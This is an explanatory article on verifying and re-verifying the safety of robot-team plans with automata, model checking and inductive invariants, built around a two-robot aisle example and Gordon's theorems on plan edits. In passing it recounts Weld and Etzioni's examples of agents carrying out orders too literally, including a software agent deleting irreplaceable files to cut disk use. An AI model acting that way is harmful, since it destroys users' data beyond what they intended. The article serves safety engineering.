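# Re-checking the safety of plans for robot teams after they are generated, generalised or extended

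## What are an agent's plan, a joint plan and a safety invariant?

Plan verification uses exhaustive search or mathematical proof to check, before a robot or software agent acts, that nothing its plan allows will break a stated rule. Re-verification repeats the check after the plan has changed. It matters most for teams that share space or equipment, because a change to one robot's plan can make a collision possible even when the new plan looks harmless on its own.

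Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describe planning as choosing and organising actions, for web-based service agents as well as robots. These agents seldom keep the same plan permanently. They may need a new one when a rover's transmitter fails, or when a factory takes an order that its robots have never handled. The person or program writing the new plan will usually focus on getting the job done, so the new plan may break safety rules that the old one obeyed.

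### Two robots and one aisle

Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, share an aisle too narrow for both. Each robot is always OUTSIDE the aisle, WAITING at its entrance, or INSIDE it, and both start OUTSIDE. At each time step, a robot either stays put or makes its next move. Whether it may move depends on where both robots were when the step began.

| Move | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | always | always |
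| OUTSIDE to WAITING | always | always |
| WAITING to INSIDE | if B is not INSIDE | only if A is OUTSIDE |
| INSIDE to OUTSIDE | always | always |

The two robots differ in one row. When both are WAITING, A may enter and B may not, so A has priority.

Each robot's column is a plan, and a plan of this form is a finite-state automaton: a finite set of states, one or more of them marked as starting states, and a condition for every possible change of state. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, writes the automaton as a triple of states, transition conditions and initial states. The condition for A to go from WAITING to INSIDE is "B is not INSIDE". The condition for A to go straight from OUTSIDE to INSIDE is "never", which is another way of saying that no such move exists. (Gordon's conditions refer to the actions that the agents take during a step, where the aisle's refer to positions.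 This changes the bookkeeping and little else.)

The table doesn't specify which of the permitted moves a robot will make. A WAITING robot with a clear aisle may go in now, ten steps later, or not at all. When the robot is working, something must determine its choice, perhaps a sensor reading or a delivery deadline, but Gordon deliberately leaves this out of the plan. It isn't needed if a safety rule holds for every choice the robot could make.

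A run is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and obeys the plan's conditions at every step. If B keeps out of the way, A's plan allows the run OUTSIDE, WAITING, INSIDE, OUTSIDE and so on for ever. It also allows A to stay OUTSIDE for ever. The plan has only three states and a few rules, but it allows infinitely many runs, and it amounts to the set of all of them. Calling a plan safe is a claim about every run in that set, including the unexpected ones.

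### Why a list of actions is not enough

In much of artificial intelligence, "plan" has meant something simpler, a fixed sequence of actions. Here, robot A's plan could be to queue, enter and leave, and robot B's could be to queue, wait two steps and then enter. If there are no delays, A enters on step two and leaves on step three, and B enters on step four. But if a fallen box keeps A inside for one extra step, B still enters on step four. The automaton plan avoids this problem because B's entry depends on where A is, not on the number of steps taken.

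A list of actions is a reasonable plan in a static world. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) uses plans of this kind and states the assumptions behind them, which are that the agent knows the initial situation completely, that nothing but the agent changes anything, and that every action has a predictable effect. A second robot in the aisle violates the second assumption, because it changes things too.

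A policy, which maps each state of the world to an action, lies between the list and the automaton. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for the same textbook, gives an instruction that no policy can express: try the door twice, and if it stays shut, go to another door. The door looks the same after the first failure as before, so an agent following a policy would repeat the same action forever. The agent needs an internal state that records how many times it has tried, which an automaton provides.

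Gordon adds that automaton plans can run indefinitely, with learning interleaved, and that separately written plans combine easily into a team plan. However, when Gordon wrote, far more research had gone into generating classical plans automatically, and a set of rules can often express the same behaviour more briefly. Gordon still prefers automata wherever a plan needs formal verification, because rules interact in ways that are very hard to check.

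### The joint plan

"Never both in the aisle" is a condition on A's and B's plans taken together. Each plan rightly has an INSIDE state, but it would be unsafe for both robots to be in that state at once. Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, make the same point about factory robots. Tasks that are each feasible for a single agent can be unsafe together, because the agents compete for a resource or because the combined plan makes one depend on another.

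The joint plan, or product, is the automaton for the whole team. Its states are tuples with one entry per agent, so (WAITING, INSIDE) means that A is WAITING and B is INSIDE. Three positions for A times three for B gives nine joint states. A joint move is possible exactly when each robot's own plan permits its part of the move. In symbols, if M_A and M_B are the transition conditions of the two plans, then

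M((a, b), (a′, b′)) = M_A(a, a′) ∧ M_B(b, b′),

where ∧ means "and". From (WAITING, WAITING) the team can stay as it is or go to (INSIDE, WAITING), and nothing else, since B may not enter while A is anywhere but OUTSIDE. From (OUTSIDE, WAITING) both robots can move in the same step, A to the mouth of the aisle and B into it, which gives (WAITING, INSIDE).

Both robots get their work done in a joint run that starts at (OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE), goes to (WAITING, WAITING), and then repeats four states forever: (INSIDE, WAITING), (OUTSIDE, WAITING), (WAITING, INSIDE), (WAITING, OUTSIDE). Verification researchers call a finite beginning followed by a loop a lasso. Lassos matter because a plan with finitely many states must eventually revisit a state if it runs forever.

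Nine combinations can be written down, but not all of them are necessarily reachable. A joint state is reachable only if some allowed run gets to it from the start. One of the nine is (INSIDE, INSIDE), and the aisle is safe only if no allowed run reaches it.

The product makes all the robots step at the same time, which real robots do only if someone synchronises them. The number of joint states also grows quickly with the size of the team. If each robot has three positions, n robots have 3ⁿ joint states, so a team of ten has 59,049.

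Gordon considers two arrangements for the joint plan. In the first, every agent carries a copy of the joint plan and acts from it. In the second, each agent carries its own plan, and the agent with the most computing power collects the plans, forms their product and checks it. The joint plan then exists only for the check.

### Invariants and response properties

An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of every run. For the aisle, the invariant is mutual exclusion, meaning that at most one robot is INSIDE at a time. Baier and Katoen (2008) show in their standard textbook, *Principles of Model Checking*, that an invariant holds of a system exactly when its condition is true in every reachable state. This makes invariants unusually easy to work with, because one can judge each state without considering how the team got there or where it will go next.

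Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, puts the rule in one line. The symbol □ means "always" and ¬ means "not":

□¬(A is INSIDE ∧ B is INSIDE).

The general pattern is □¬p, "always not p", where p describes what must never happen. Many authors write G, for "globally", instead of □.

A rule of this kind is silent about whether any work gets done. Two robots that stay OUTSIDE for ever obey mutual exclusion perfectly, and Baier and Katoen raise this very objection about programs that never enter the section of code they are meant to share. So designers add response properties, which require that whenever one event happens another follows sooner or later. With ◇ for "eventually" and → for "if … then", the pattern is □(p → ◇q): always, if p then eventually q. For robot B it might read

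□(B is WAITING → ◇ B is INSIDE).

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a response after a million steps would still satisfy the formula. Rules that need a deadline can be written in a timed logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, which attaches a time interval to each temporal operator, so a rule can require a response within, say, a minute.

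The aisle plan fails this response property. Suppose B goes to the mouth of the aisle while A stays OUTSIDE, and A then queues, enters and leaves, over and over. Each time A is OUTSIDE, B has one step in which it may enter, but it stays put, which the table always permits. Whether this is a fault in the plan is debatable. B always gets in if we assume that a robot which keeps getting the chance to make a move will eventually make it. Computer scientists call this a fairness assumption, and response properties often depend on one. Mutual exclusion does not, because it must hold however often the robots stay put.

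Gordon's running example has the same two kinds of rule. A lander on another planet works with two rovers, one that collects samples far away and one that carries them back. The invariant forbids the carrier from delivering to the lander while the lander is transmitting to Earth. The response property requires that once the far rover has delivered, the lander eventually receives. Here p and q are actions rather than positions, as they were in the aisle example, but the formulas have the same form. The three plans have two, two and three states, so their product has only twelve, but Gordon remarks that most readers would still find it difficult or impossible to tell by inspection whether the rules hold.

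### What model checking returns

Model checking automatically searches the reachable states of a finite model to decide whether a property holds. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recount how two groups arrived at the method independently in the early 1980s. Until then, verifying a program mostly meant writing a proof by hand, which did not scale to large programs. Model checking narrowed the question to whether a formula is true in a given finite structure from a given starting state, which a computer can settle by search.

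The checker reports whether the property holds, and if it doesn't, normally supplies a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. For an invariant, the counterexample is a finite path from the start to the first state that violates it. For a response property, it is a lasso, such as the one in which B waits forever while A goes round. A finite path isn't enough because the missing response could still come later. Clarke and colleagues write that some people use model checking just for the counterexamples, which show an engineer where to look.

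A yes from the model checker means the property holds in every run of the model, whereas simulation covers only the runs that somebody tried. Gordon cites a case where this difference mattered, in which a checker found an error in the design of a system meant to steady buildings during earthquakes. The error would have made the shaking worse. Gordon's checker confirmed both properties for the rovers and the lander. For the aisle, the checker has to determine whether a search from (OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE) can reach (INSIDE, INSIDE).

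### Where plans come from, and who posed the problem

Engineers write many plans by hand, but planning programs can also derive them. Tumova and colleagues describe methods that take a model of the robot and a temporal-logic formula, then either construct behaviour that satisfies the formula or report that none exists. A plan built this way is correct by design, but only relative to the model and the formula, and the guarantee does not cover later edits.

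In the version of evolutionary search that Gordon assumes, each agent starts with a population of random automata. A program perturbs them, scores the offspring on how well they do the job in simulation, and keeps the better ones. This selection can make a plan much better at its job, but it doesn't strictly guarantee that the plan will never do certain things, so Gordon verifies the evolved plans before the agents go into service.

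Language models are the newest source of plans. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) lists several systems that use them to plan for robot teams, including SMART-LLM, which prompts a model to split up a task, form coalitions of robots and allocate the parts. In the factory system of Lim and colleagues, a language model turns a product request in ordinary English into a graph of tasks, and a program compiles the graph into a joint automaton that a checker can search. This plan needs checking because the model may misidentify which robots can safely work at the same time.

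The safety concern predates all of these systems. Weld and Etzioni took it from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. They gave two examples of orders carried out too literally. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Their paper was a "call to arms", arguing that before releasing autonomous agents, people need "some credible and computationally tractable means of making them obey Asimov's First Law".

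Tractability is the difficult requirement, because an agent that had to prove each action harmless in a rich logic might never act. Weld and Etzioni therefore proposed a modest constraint called dont-disturb, which names a condition the agent must not make false. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If it finds a threat, it can add a step that removes the danger, such as copying a file to tape first, or it can reject the action. When no safe way remains, the agent refuses the order.

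A dont-disturb constraint is similar to an invariant but weaker, because it protects only what was true when the agent received its command. If both robots were already INSIDE at the start, the invariant would be violated immediately, but the dont-disturb constraint would not. Weld and Etzioni chose the weaker form because it guarantees that no set of constraints can contradict itself. They did not claim to have found the right definition of harm, and they ended with a list of open questions. They considered the most important one to be how to do without the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

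Gordon addressed the need for agents that rewrite their own plans while they work, alone or in a team. Their plans can drift from what the designers verified, and a full check after every change may take too long. To keep such agents within fixed constraints while still letting them respond in time, Gordon proposed verifying the plans before the agents go into service, checking them again after each change unless that kind of change provably cannot break the constraints, and using any counterexample to guide the repair.

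## How do you test that two robots are never in the same region at once?

The aisle plans are small enough to check by hand. Mutual exclusion fails only at (INSIDE, INSIDE), so the check is a depth-first search for that joint state. The search starts at (OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE), lists every joint state the team can reach in one step, moves to one it has not visited, and repeats the process there. When a state leads nowhere new, the search backs up to the most recent state that still has an untried move.

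The table lists the joint states in the order the search first reaches them. Each state has a two-letter label, with A's position first, so OW means A is OUTSIDE and B is WAITING.

| Visit | Joint state | Possible joint states one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OO | OO, OW, WO, WW |
| 2 | OW | OW, OI, WW, WI |
| 3 | OI | OO, OI, WO, WI |
| 4 | WO | WO, WW, IO, IW |
| 5 | WW | WW, IW |
| 6 | IW | OW, IW |
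| 7 | IO | OO, OW, IO, IW |
| 8 | WI | WO, WI |

Every state in the last column also has its own row, so no states remain to visit. The search found eight joint states, and none of them is II, where both robots are INSIDE, so the invariant holds.

The team can never reach II, because no other state leads to it and it is not a starting state. To be in II after a step, each robot must either be INSIDE already or enter during that step, so the team must come from IW, WI, WW or II itself. From IW, B would have to enter while A is INSIDE, and from WI, A would have to enter while B is INSIDE, but the plans permit neither. From WW, both would have to enter together, but B may enter only when A is OUTSIDE. (If the robots moved strictly in turn, WW could not lead to II in one step under any rules.)

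Baier and Katoen mention that a checker can also search backwards from the bad states. For the aisle, this search would finish after looking at one state instead of eight. A backward search isn't always shorter, because it can explore states that no run reaches.

### The algorithm, and what it costs

In pseudocode, the forward search is:

```
visited = empty set
for each starting state s:
    if s is not in visited: search(s, [s])
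report SAFE

search(s, path):
    if s breaks the invariant: report UNSAFE, print path, stop
    add s to visited
    for each joint state t that one step can reach from s:
        if t is not in visited: search(t, path + [t])
```

The variable `path` holds the states between the start and the current one, so if the search finds a violation, it can print a run that leads there. Magee and Kramer (2015) give an example of such a run in *Logical Properties*, slides for a course on concurrent programs. Two processes share a semaphore, a counter that a process must lower before it enters the shared section and raise again after it leaves. The counter cannot go below zero, so if it starts at 1, only one process can be in the section at a time. Magee and Kramer start it at 2. In the four-event counterexample, the first process lowers the counter and enters, then the second does the same, so a reader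 can see that the starting value needs to change.

A checker is sound if every plan it passes obeys the rule, and complete if every plan it fails breaks the rule. This search is both for a finite model, and *Formal Verification* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the argument by induction. The outer loop covers the starting states. Every other reachable state is one step after another reachable state, and a search that visits the earlier state also visits the later one. The search therefore visits every reachable state, so a SAFE result is correct. It visits only states that some chain of permitted steps leads to, so an UNSAFE result is also correct. The search always finishes because there are finitely many states and it visits each at most once.

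Baier and Katoen put the running time at the order of

N(1 + |Φ|) + M,

where N is the number of reachable states, M the number of moves between them, and |Φ| the length of the condition. The aisle has N = 8 and M = 26, counting the moves in which nobody goes anywhere.

The search takes time proportional to the size of the state graph, but Tripakis warns students that the graph grows exponentially with the number of processes. Safe plans take the most work to check, because the search can stop early only if it finds a violation. To pass a safe plan, it must visit and store every reachable state.

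### Turning the rule into an automaton

Some rules depend on what has already happened. Suppose A brings pallets into the aisle and B takes them away, so B must not go in until A has been in once. The joint state OI (A outside, B inside) is then a violation before A's first visit but allowed afterwards, so a list of bad joint states cannot express this rule.

The usual remedy is to write the rule as a small automaton that follows the team's moves. The automaton for the pallet rule starts in NOT YET, moves to DONE when A goes INSIDE, and moves to VIOLATION and stays there if B goes INSIDE first. The checker forms the product of the plan and the automaton, whose states are triples of A's state, B's state and the automaton's state, such as (OUTSIDE, WAITING, NOT YET). It then looks for a reachable triple that contains VIOLATION. The aisle plans break the pallet rule in two steps, when B goes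 to the mouth of the aisle and then enters it while A stays OUTSIDE.

Baier and Katoen prove that a plan obeys such a rule exactly when no triple with a violation state is reachable. The check can therefore use the same algorithm on a bigger graph, and it takes time proportional to the size of the plan times the size of the rule. For mutual exclusion, the rule automaton needs two states, OK and VIOLATION, and the product has the same eight reachable states as before, each paired with OK. For a plain invariant, the automaton's only benefit is that one program can then check every rule. Lim and colleagues check their factory plans this way, with a separate depth-first search for each rule.

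A finite automaton can't count without bound, so the method can't recognise every violation of some safety properties. Baier and Katoen give the example of a drinks machine that must never dispense more drinks than customers have put in coins. A robot that must never deliver more parts than it has collected raises the same problem, unless its maximum load is set.

### Proving it by induction

A third method is to prove, without visiting each state, that the condition holds in every starting state and that no move can take the team from a state where it holds to one where it fails. The condition then holds in every state the team can reach, however many there are.

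The proof for the aisle takes a few lines. At the start neither robot is INSIDE. Staying, queueing and leaving never add a robot to the aisle, so only the move from WAITING to INSIDE matters. If B enters, A was OUTSIDE when the step began, and one step takes A no further than WAITING. If A enters, B was not INSIDE, and B could not enter in the same step because A was WAITING rather than OUTSIDE. Either way, at most one robot is INSIDE afterwards. The proof uses only one row of the rule table, so it would be no longer if each robot had a thousand other states for charging, loading or driving elsewhere.

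Induction can fail even when a plan is safe. Suppose a different aisle has a single key on a hook at the entrance. A robot may take the key while WAITING, may enter only if it already held the key when the step began, and hangs the key back up as it leaves. If A is INSIDE while B is WAITING with the key, the condition "not both INSIDE" holds, but B can enter on the next step, so the induction fails. No run ever reaches that state, because A could not have entered without the key, but the condition doesn't include that fact. So a failed induction, unlike a counterexample from a search, does not show that the plan is unsafe.

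We can solve this by proving the stronger condition that every robot INSIDE holds the key. This condition is true at the start, every move preserves it, and it implies mutual exclusion because there is only one key. A condition with all three properties is called an inductive invariant.

Checking an inductive invariant is usually much easier than finding one. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* that experts often spend weeks or months finding one for a distributed protocol, a set of rules by which separate computers coordinate. The team first asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a complete invariant of a protocol that commits or aborts a transaction. It ran out of time after 44 attempts. Each attempt had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but a single clause that is too strong makes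 the whole invariant fail, and the failed proof doesn't show which clause that is.

Their own program, IC3Syn, finds a state one step away from a violation and traces it back through its predecessors. When it reaches a state with no predecessor, it prompts the model only for a clause that excludes that state, and it tests the clause before keeping it. On the same protocol, this took two calls to the model and 171 seconds. IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test set, and Cao and colleagues then proved them for any number of participants.

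### What "in the aisle" has to mean

A sound and complete check gives a true verdict about the model. Whether that verdict also holds for the robots depends on how the model defines INSIDE, and several natural definitions are wrong.

The test needs to check whether both robots are inside the region, not just whether they enter at the same moment. Logs of robot work mostly record events, so a rule based on them may only forbid "A enters" and "B enters" from happening together. This permits A to enter on step three and B on step four, with A still there. The mutual-exclusion formula that Lim and colleagues use, G¬(c ∧ d), has this form, since c and d each stand for the observation of a task event. It would also forbid shared occupancy, but only if the program that labels the joint states kept each label on for as long as the robot remained in place. Gordon's rule for the lander is also about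 actions, but it avoids this problem because an agent takes an action on every step, and a rover that is still delivering takes the deliver action again.

Magee and Kramer use fluents, which are conditions that some events switch on and others switch off. For example, "robot A is in the aisle" is false at first, becomes true when A enters, and stays true until A leaves. The rule forbids the two robots' fluents from being true at the same time, and Magee and Kramer's tool compiles this rule into an automaton with an error state.

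Fluents also keep rules short. On a single-lane bridge, any number of cars may cross together if they all go the same way. An engineer who writes this rule directly as an automaton has to include a count of the cars on the bridge. If colour marks a car's direction, the rule takes one line with fluents: a red car and a blue car are never on the bridge at once. An aisle that admits a convoy in one direction would need the same kind of rule.

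Even a correct rule about occupancy can miss a collision that happens between two steps. Divide the aisle into cells, with A in cell 1 and B in cell 2. One step later A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 1. They share a cell in neither joint state, so a search that checks only states finds nothing wrong, although the robots would have had to drive through each other. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, call this a swapping conflict. If π_A[x] is A's cell after x steps, a swap occurs when

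π_A[x+1] = π_B[x] and π_B[x+1] = π_A[x].

The formula compares two successive moments, so an invariant on current positions can't express it. Either the checker must test every move as well as every state, which adds one line to the algorithm's inner loop, or the model must store each robot's previous cell as part of its state.

A stricter rule forbids a robot from moving into a cell that another robot occupied one step earlier. Stern and colleagues call this a following conflict and note that banning it also rules out swaps. The aisle plans already apply this rule to the aisle as a whole, because neither robot may enter unless the aisle was empty when the step began. The rule slows robots down because they can no longer drive directly behind one another. Most search-based planners for robot routes ban swaps and allow following.

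Real robots with obstacle sensors would probably stop face to face rather than crash. Stopping hardly solves the problem, because the robots may then block each other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) lists deadlock as a possible result of a swapping conflict.

The standard pathfinding model also assumes that every action takes exactly one step and that a robot is in exactly one place at a time. But a robot one metre long, driving at half a metre per second, takes two seconds to cross the threshold of an aisle, during which it is partly in and partly out. It is safest to count the aisle as occupied from the start of the entry to the end of the exit. INSIDE must therefore begin before the robot crosses the line and end when a sensor confirms that the back of the robot is clear, not when the controller orders it to leave. Some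 logics have duration built in. *Kamp Theorem for Pomset Languages of Higher Dimensional Automata* (2024) presents one in which events can overlap, and mutual exclusion is the requirement that two uses of the shared resource never overlap.

The test also needs a margin in space to allow for the robot's size and errors in its estimated position. If the controller tracks the robot's centre, the nose is 50 centimetres ahead of that point, and the position estimate can be wrong by 10 centimetres, then the nose may be at the threshold when the centre seems to be 60 centimetres short of it. INSIDE therefore has to begin at least 60 centimetres before the threshold, and further back if the robot needs room to brake.

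A checker can also compare the robots' shapes directly. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) compares each robot's outline with the space other robots occupy, at every cell and halfway along every move. This check could miss two corners that touch a quarter of the way along a move, unless the outline includes a margin.

Timetables need a margin in time. Stern and colleagues describe k-robust plans, in which a robot can run up to k steps late without causing a conflict. The aisle plans don't need this margin because B waits until A is OUTSIDE, however long that takes. But all margins in space reduce what the team can do. If the margins around two neighbouring aisles overlap, the aisles may have to become a single region, which only one robot can use at a time.

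### Plans that pass because nothing happens

Even with the most careful definition of INSIDE, a plan can pass the test and still be useless. Suppose a typo in the entry conditions lets each robot enter only if the other is INSIDE. Neither can go first, so neither ever enters. The search visits OO, OW, WO and WW, finds no violation, and reports SAFE.

Verification researchers call a property vacuous when it passes for the wrong reason. The classic case is a condition that never comes true. For example, "Whenever A is WAITING, A eventually gets INSIDE" holds in a plan where A is never WAITING. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues identified the problem for temporal formulas in 2001, and checking for it has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers. The paper adds that no equivalent exists for the hand-written tests that software agents' work typically has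 to pass.

For the aisle, an easy safeguard is to use the checker to test states that ought to be reachable, such as whether A can ever be INSIDE and whether B can. The original plans have IO and OI among their eight states, and the mistyped ones have neither.

This safeguard can miss a deadlock. Under B's entry rule, a robot may go in only if the other is OUTSIDE. If both robots follow this rule and arrive at the mouth of the aisle together, each has to wait for the other, and neither can back out because the plans contain no move from WAITING to OUTSIDE. The search still visits the same eight states and returns the same verdict. The only difference in the graph is that WW used to lead to IW and now leads only to itself.

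The standard deadlock test would also miss this. In Tripakis's version, the checker searches for reachable states with no next state, which it can do in the same pass as the invariant check. But WW has itself as a next state, because a robot may always stay put.

True dead ends in a model can cause a different problem, because formulas such as □¬p cover only infinite runs. If the robots jammed for good whenever they collided, no infinite run would contain a collision, and "always no collision" would be formally true. Tripakis therefore advises checking for deadlock before checking invariants.

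Mutual exclusion must therefore be checked together with a progress property. A weak one is that, from every reachable state, the team can still get a robot INSIDE. The original plans pass this test, but the version that gives both robots B's rule fails it at WW. Passing does not guarantee that B ever gets in, since A could be the robot that enters every time. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) considers a mediator that is allowed never to select the second of two processes, and remarks that people would not commonly accept it as a valid protocol.

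The response property □(B is WAITING → ◇ B is INSIDE) protects B from waiting forever, and a checker can test it by looking for loops. In Gordon's method, a small automaton represents the violation. For the aisle, it would enter a bad state when B first starts WAITING and leave that state for good when B gets INSIDE. Tracking only the first wait is enough here, because every joint state in which B is WAITING can already occur during that wait. A counterexample is a lasso (a path leading into a loop) whose loop stays in the bad state. So whenever the search of the product reaches a bad state, it starts a second search from there for a path back to the same state.

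The original plans pass this test only under an assumption of strong fairness. Under weak fairness, the checker ignores loops in which a move is always available but the robot never makes it. *An introduction to model checking* (2008) uses this option to verify that a lift eventually serves every request. Weak fairness is not enough for B, because B can enter only intermittently as A comes and goes. Strong fairness excludes this loop because it also covers moves that become available again and again. The version that deadlocks fails under both kinds of fairness, because neither robot can enter at WW.

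Another option is to test whether B gets permission to enter, regardless of whether it then enters. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* uses this test, and does not count it as a fault in the protocol if a process may enter but doesn't. For the aisle, the property becomes □(B is WAITING → ◇ A is OUTSIDE), since B only needs A to be outside. It holds provided that A never stalls permanently in the aisle or at its mouth. Searching the two plans cannot establish this, because it depends on A's motors, battery and workload.

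## Why must a safe plan be checked again after it is generalised or extended?

A passed check covers the runs that the plan allowed when it was checked. An edit can make the plan allow other runs, which the old result does not cover.

Robots have many reasons to change their plans while working. In *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, an interview by Muehlhauser, Spears (formerly Gordon) gives the example of a lander whose plan lets it move on from transmitting only after a rover, R1, has received the data. If R1's radio fails permanently, the lander will wait forever, so it replaces R1 with R2 in that condition. This changes only one name, but the plan now allows runs in which R2 received the data and R1 did not, and nobody has checked those runs.

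### A wider rule for B and a shortcut for A

In the original aisle plans, B may enter only if A is OUTSIDE, so A keeps B out of an empty aisle by queueing. Suppose a warehouse manager finds this wasteful and lets B enter while A is WAITING too. This generalises B's plan, because it only widens the condition on an existing move, the one from WAITING to INSIDE. B may now enter if A is not INSIDE. A could already enter if B was not INSIDE, so the new rule is easy to mistake for a safe one.

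The changed plans allow a collision in two steps:

(OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE) → (WAITING, WAITING) → (INSIDE, INSIDE).

The robots queue at the same moment, each finds that the other is not INSIDE, and both go in. Under the old rule, A had priority when both were WAITING, but now neither robot does.

Next, go back to the original plans and change A's instead. A often arrives at a clear aisle, where stopping to queue costs it a step. Someone therefore adds a shortcut, a move straight from OUTSIDE to INSIDE, which A may use if B is not INSIDE. This extends A's plan, because it had no such move before. The collision again takes two steps:

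(OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE) → (OUTSIDE, WAITING) → (INSIDE, INSIDE).

B queues while A stays OUTSIDE. B may then enter because A is OUTSIDE, and A may enter because B is only WAITING, so they enter together.

The earlier proof by induction relied on two facts: A is OUTSIDE whenever B starts to enter, and one step takes A no further than WAITING. The wider rule makes the first fact false, and the shortcut makes the second false. The shortcut is perhaps more worrying, because nobody changed B's plan. B's rule was safe only because of a fact about A's plan, and nothing in B's plan records this dependence.

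Most of the joint moves these edits add are harmless. The wider rule adds two, both from (WAITING, WAITING), and one of them just lets B go in first. The shortcut adds four, and three of them end with A alone in the aisle. In each case, the one remaining move leads to the collision. This happens only if both robots enter in the same step, so someone could test the new plans for an afternoon and never see it.

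Both edits would be safe if only one robot could move at a time. The first robot to enter would be INSIDE when the other's turn came, so the other would have to wait. A checker that models the robots as taking turns would therefore pass both edits, and that result would be correct for a warehouse whose controller enforces turns.

### Fewer runs are safe, more runs may not be

A plan has a property if every run it allows has that property. Gordon's first two theorems follow from this almost at once. Write L(S) for the set of runs that plan S allows. (Strictly, it is the set of infinite sequences of actions, which Gordon calls the language of the plan.)

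**Theorem 1.** If S has every move that S′ has, then S allows every run that S′ allows, i.e. L(S′) ⊆ L(S).

Every run of S′ is also a run of S, because each step of the run uses a move of S′, and S has every move that S′ has.

**Theorem 2.** If S and S′ are identical except that one move has the condition y in S′ and y ∨ z ("y or z") in S, then L(S′) ⊆ L(S).

The proof is the same, because any step that satisfied y also satisfies y ∨ z.

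Suppose S has passed its check and someone deletes a move or narrows a condition to produce S′. Every run of S′ is also a run of S, and every run of S has the property, so every run of S′ has it too. This argument works for a plan of any size and requires no search.

Deleting a move does not break a response property, even if the move lies on the way from the event to the response. Gordon explains that the deletion also removes every run that used the move. Any run that remains was there before and reached its response without that move.

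The argument does not hold in the other direction. When S′ is changed into S, the old check covers only the runs in L(S′), and S may allow others. In Gordon's counterexample, the invariant is □¬p and the change adds a reachable move whose condition is p, so the new plan can violate the invariant. The two aisle edits are also counterexamples.

Baier and Katoen prove the same result for linear-time properties, which are conditions that each run meets or fails on its own. They also prove the converse, that the new plan has no new runs if every such property of the old plan carries over to it. The proof uses the property "this run is one that the old plan allowed". The old plan has this property by definition, and the new plan has it only if the edit added no runs. So no edit that adds runs is safe for every possible rule, and a check has to establish whether the edit is safe for the rules that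 matter.

Baier and Katoen's own example is the wider aisle rule in reverse. Two processes share a section of code, and when both are waiting, either may go first. This is safe because the processes move one at a time. Baier and Katoen then give the first process priority by deleting the second's move when both are waiting, and mutual exclusion carries over without a new proof. If the designers had started from the version with priority and restored the deleted move, the theorem would not have helped, and they would have needed a check to establish that the result was safe.

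In this theory a "new run" means one that differs in something the rules can mention. If B logs the times at which A passes, and no move depends on the log, the robots' positions follow the same sequences as before. Djoko Djoko, Douence and Fradet (2009), in *Aspects Preserving Properties*, classify additions to ordinary programs in a similar way. They study a style of programming in which a tool inserts code into an existing program. They warn that this can invalidate crucial properties of the original, but identify categories of insertion that preserve certain classes of properties. An "observer", for example, adds instructions and its own memory but does not change the program's state or control flow.

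### Edits that take from one move and give to another

Gordon assumes that an agent's plan covers whatever the other agents may do, so an edit that removes a condition from one move usually has to add it to another. Suppose an edit changes the plan so that in state v₁, condition z sends the agent to v₃ instead of v₂. By Theorems 1 and 2, removing z from the move to v₂ can't do any harm, so any danger comes from adding it to the move to v₃.

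**Theorem 3.** A type of edit always preserves every invariant if and only if it never makes a new state or action reachable.

Gordon's invariants are about actions, and □¬p holds exactly when no reachable action satisfies p. If an edit makes no new actions reachable, every action in a run of the new plan already occurred in some run of the old one, so none satisfies p if the old plan satisfied the invariant. The order of the actions may change, but that does not affect an invariant. If an edit can make new actions reachable, one of them may satisfy p and violate the invariant.

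If the plan already had a move from v₁ to v₃, the agent could already reach v₃ and could already take the action z in v₁, so the edit makes nothing new reachable and every invariant still holds. The same is true if v₃ is v₁ itself and the agent now stays where it is. But if the edit adds the move, v₃ and everything beyond it may become reachable for the first time.

Response properties are easier to break. By Gordon's fourth theorem, no kind of edit that can create a new endless repetition is guaranteed to preserve them, because the repetition may start after the trigger and the response may then never come. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that takes action a must eventually take action d. The edit makes the agent stay in the same state after taking a, instead of moving to another, so it can now repeat a forever and never take d.

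The table gives Gordon's results for the main kinds of edit. "Kept" means any plan that had the property still has it after the edit, and "check" means the plan may lose it. "One plan" covers a robot working alone and a team in which every robot has a copy of the joint plan. The last column applies to both arrangements.

| Edit | Invariants, one plan | Invariants, separate plans | Response properties |
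|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a move | kept | kept | kept |
| Specialise a move (narrow its condition) | kept | kept | kept |
| Add a move | check | check | check |
| Generalise a move (widen its condition) | check | check | check |
| Shift a condition to an existing move | kept | check | check |
| Shift a condition to staying put | kept | check | check |
| Shift a condition to a new move | check | check | check |

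One entry depends on Gordon's invariants being about actions. Generalising a move in a single plan can allow an action that the plan did not allow before, so it needs a check. It can't allow a new state, because the move already led to the same place. An invariant about positions, such as mutual exclusion in the aisle, would therefore still hold. For example, suppose both robots carry the joint plan, and one joint move has the extra condition that the floor is dry. Allowing that move on a wet floor may be unwise, but it can't put both robots INSIDE if they could not both get there on a dry floor.

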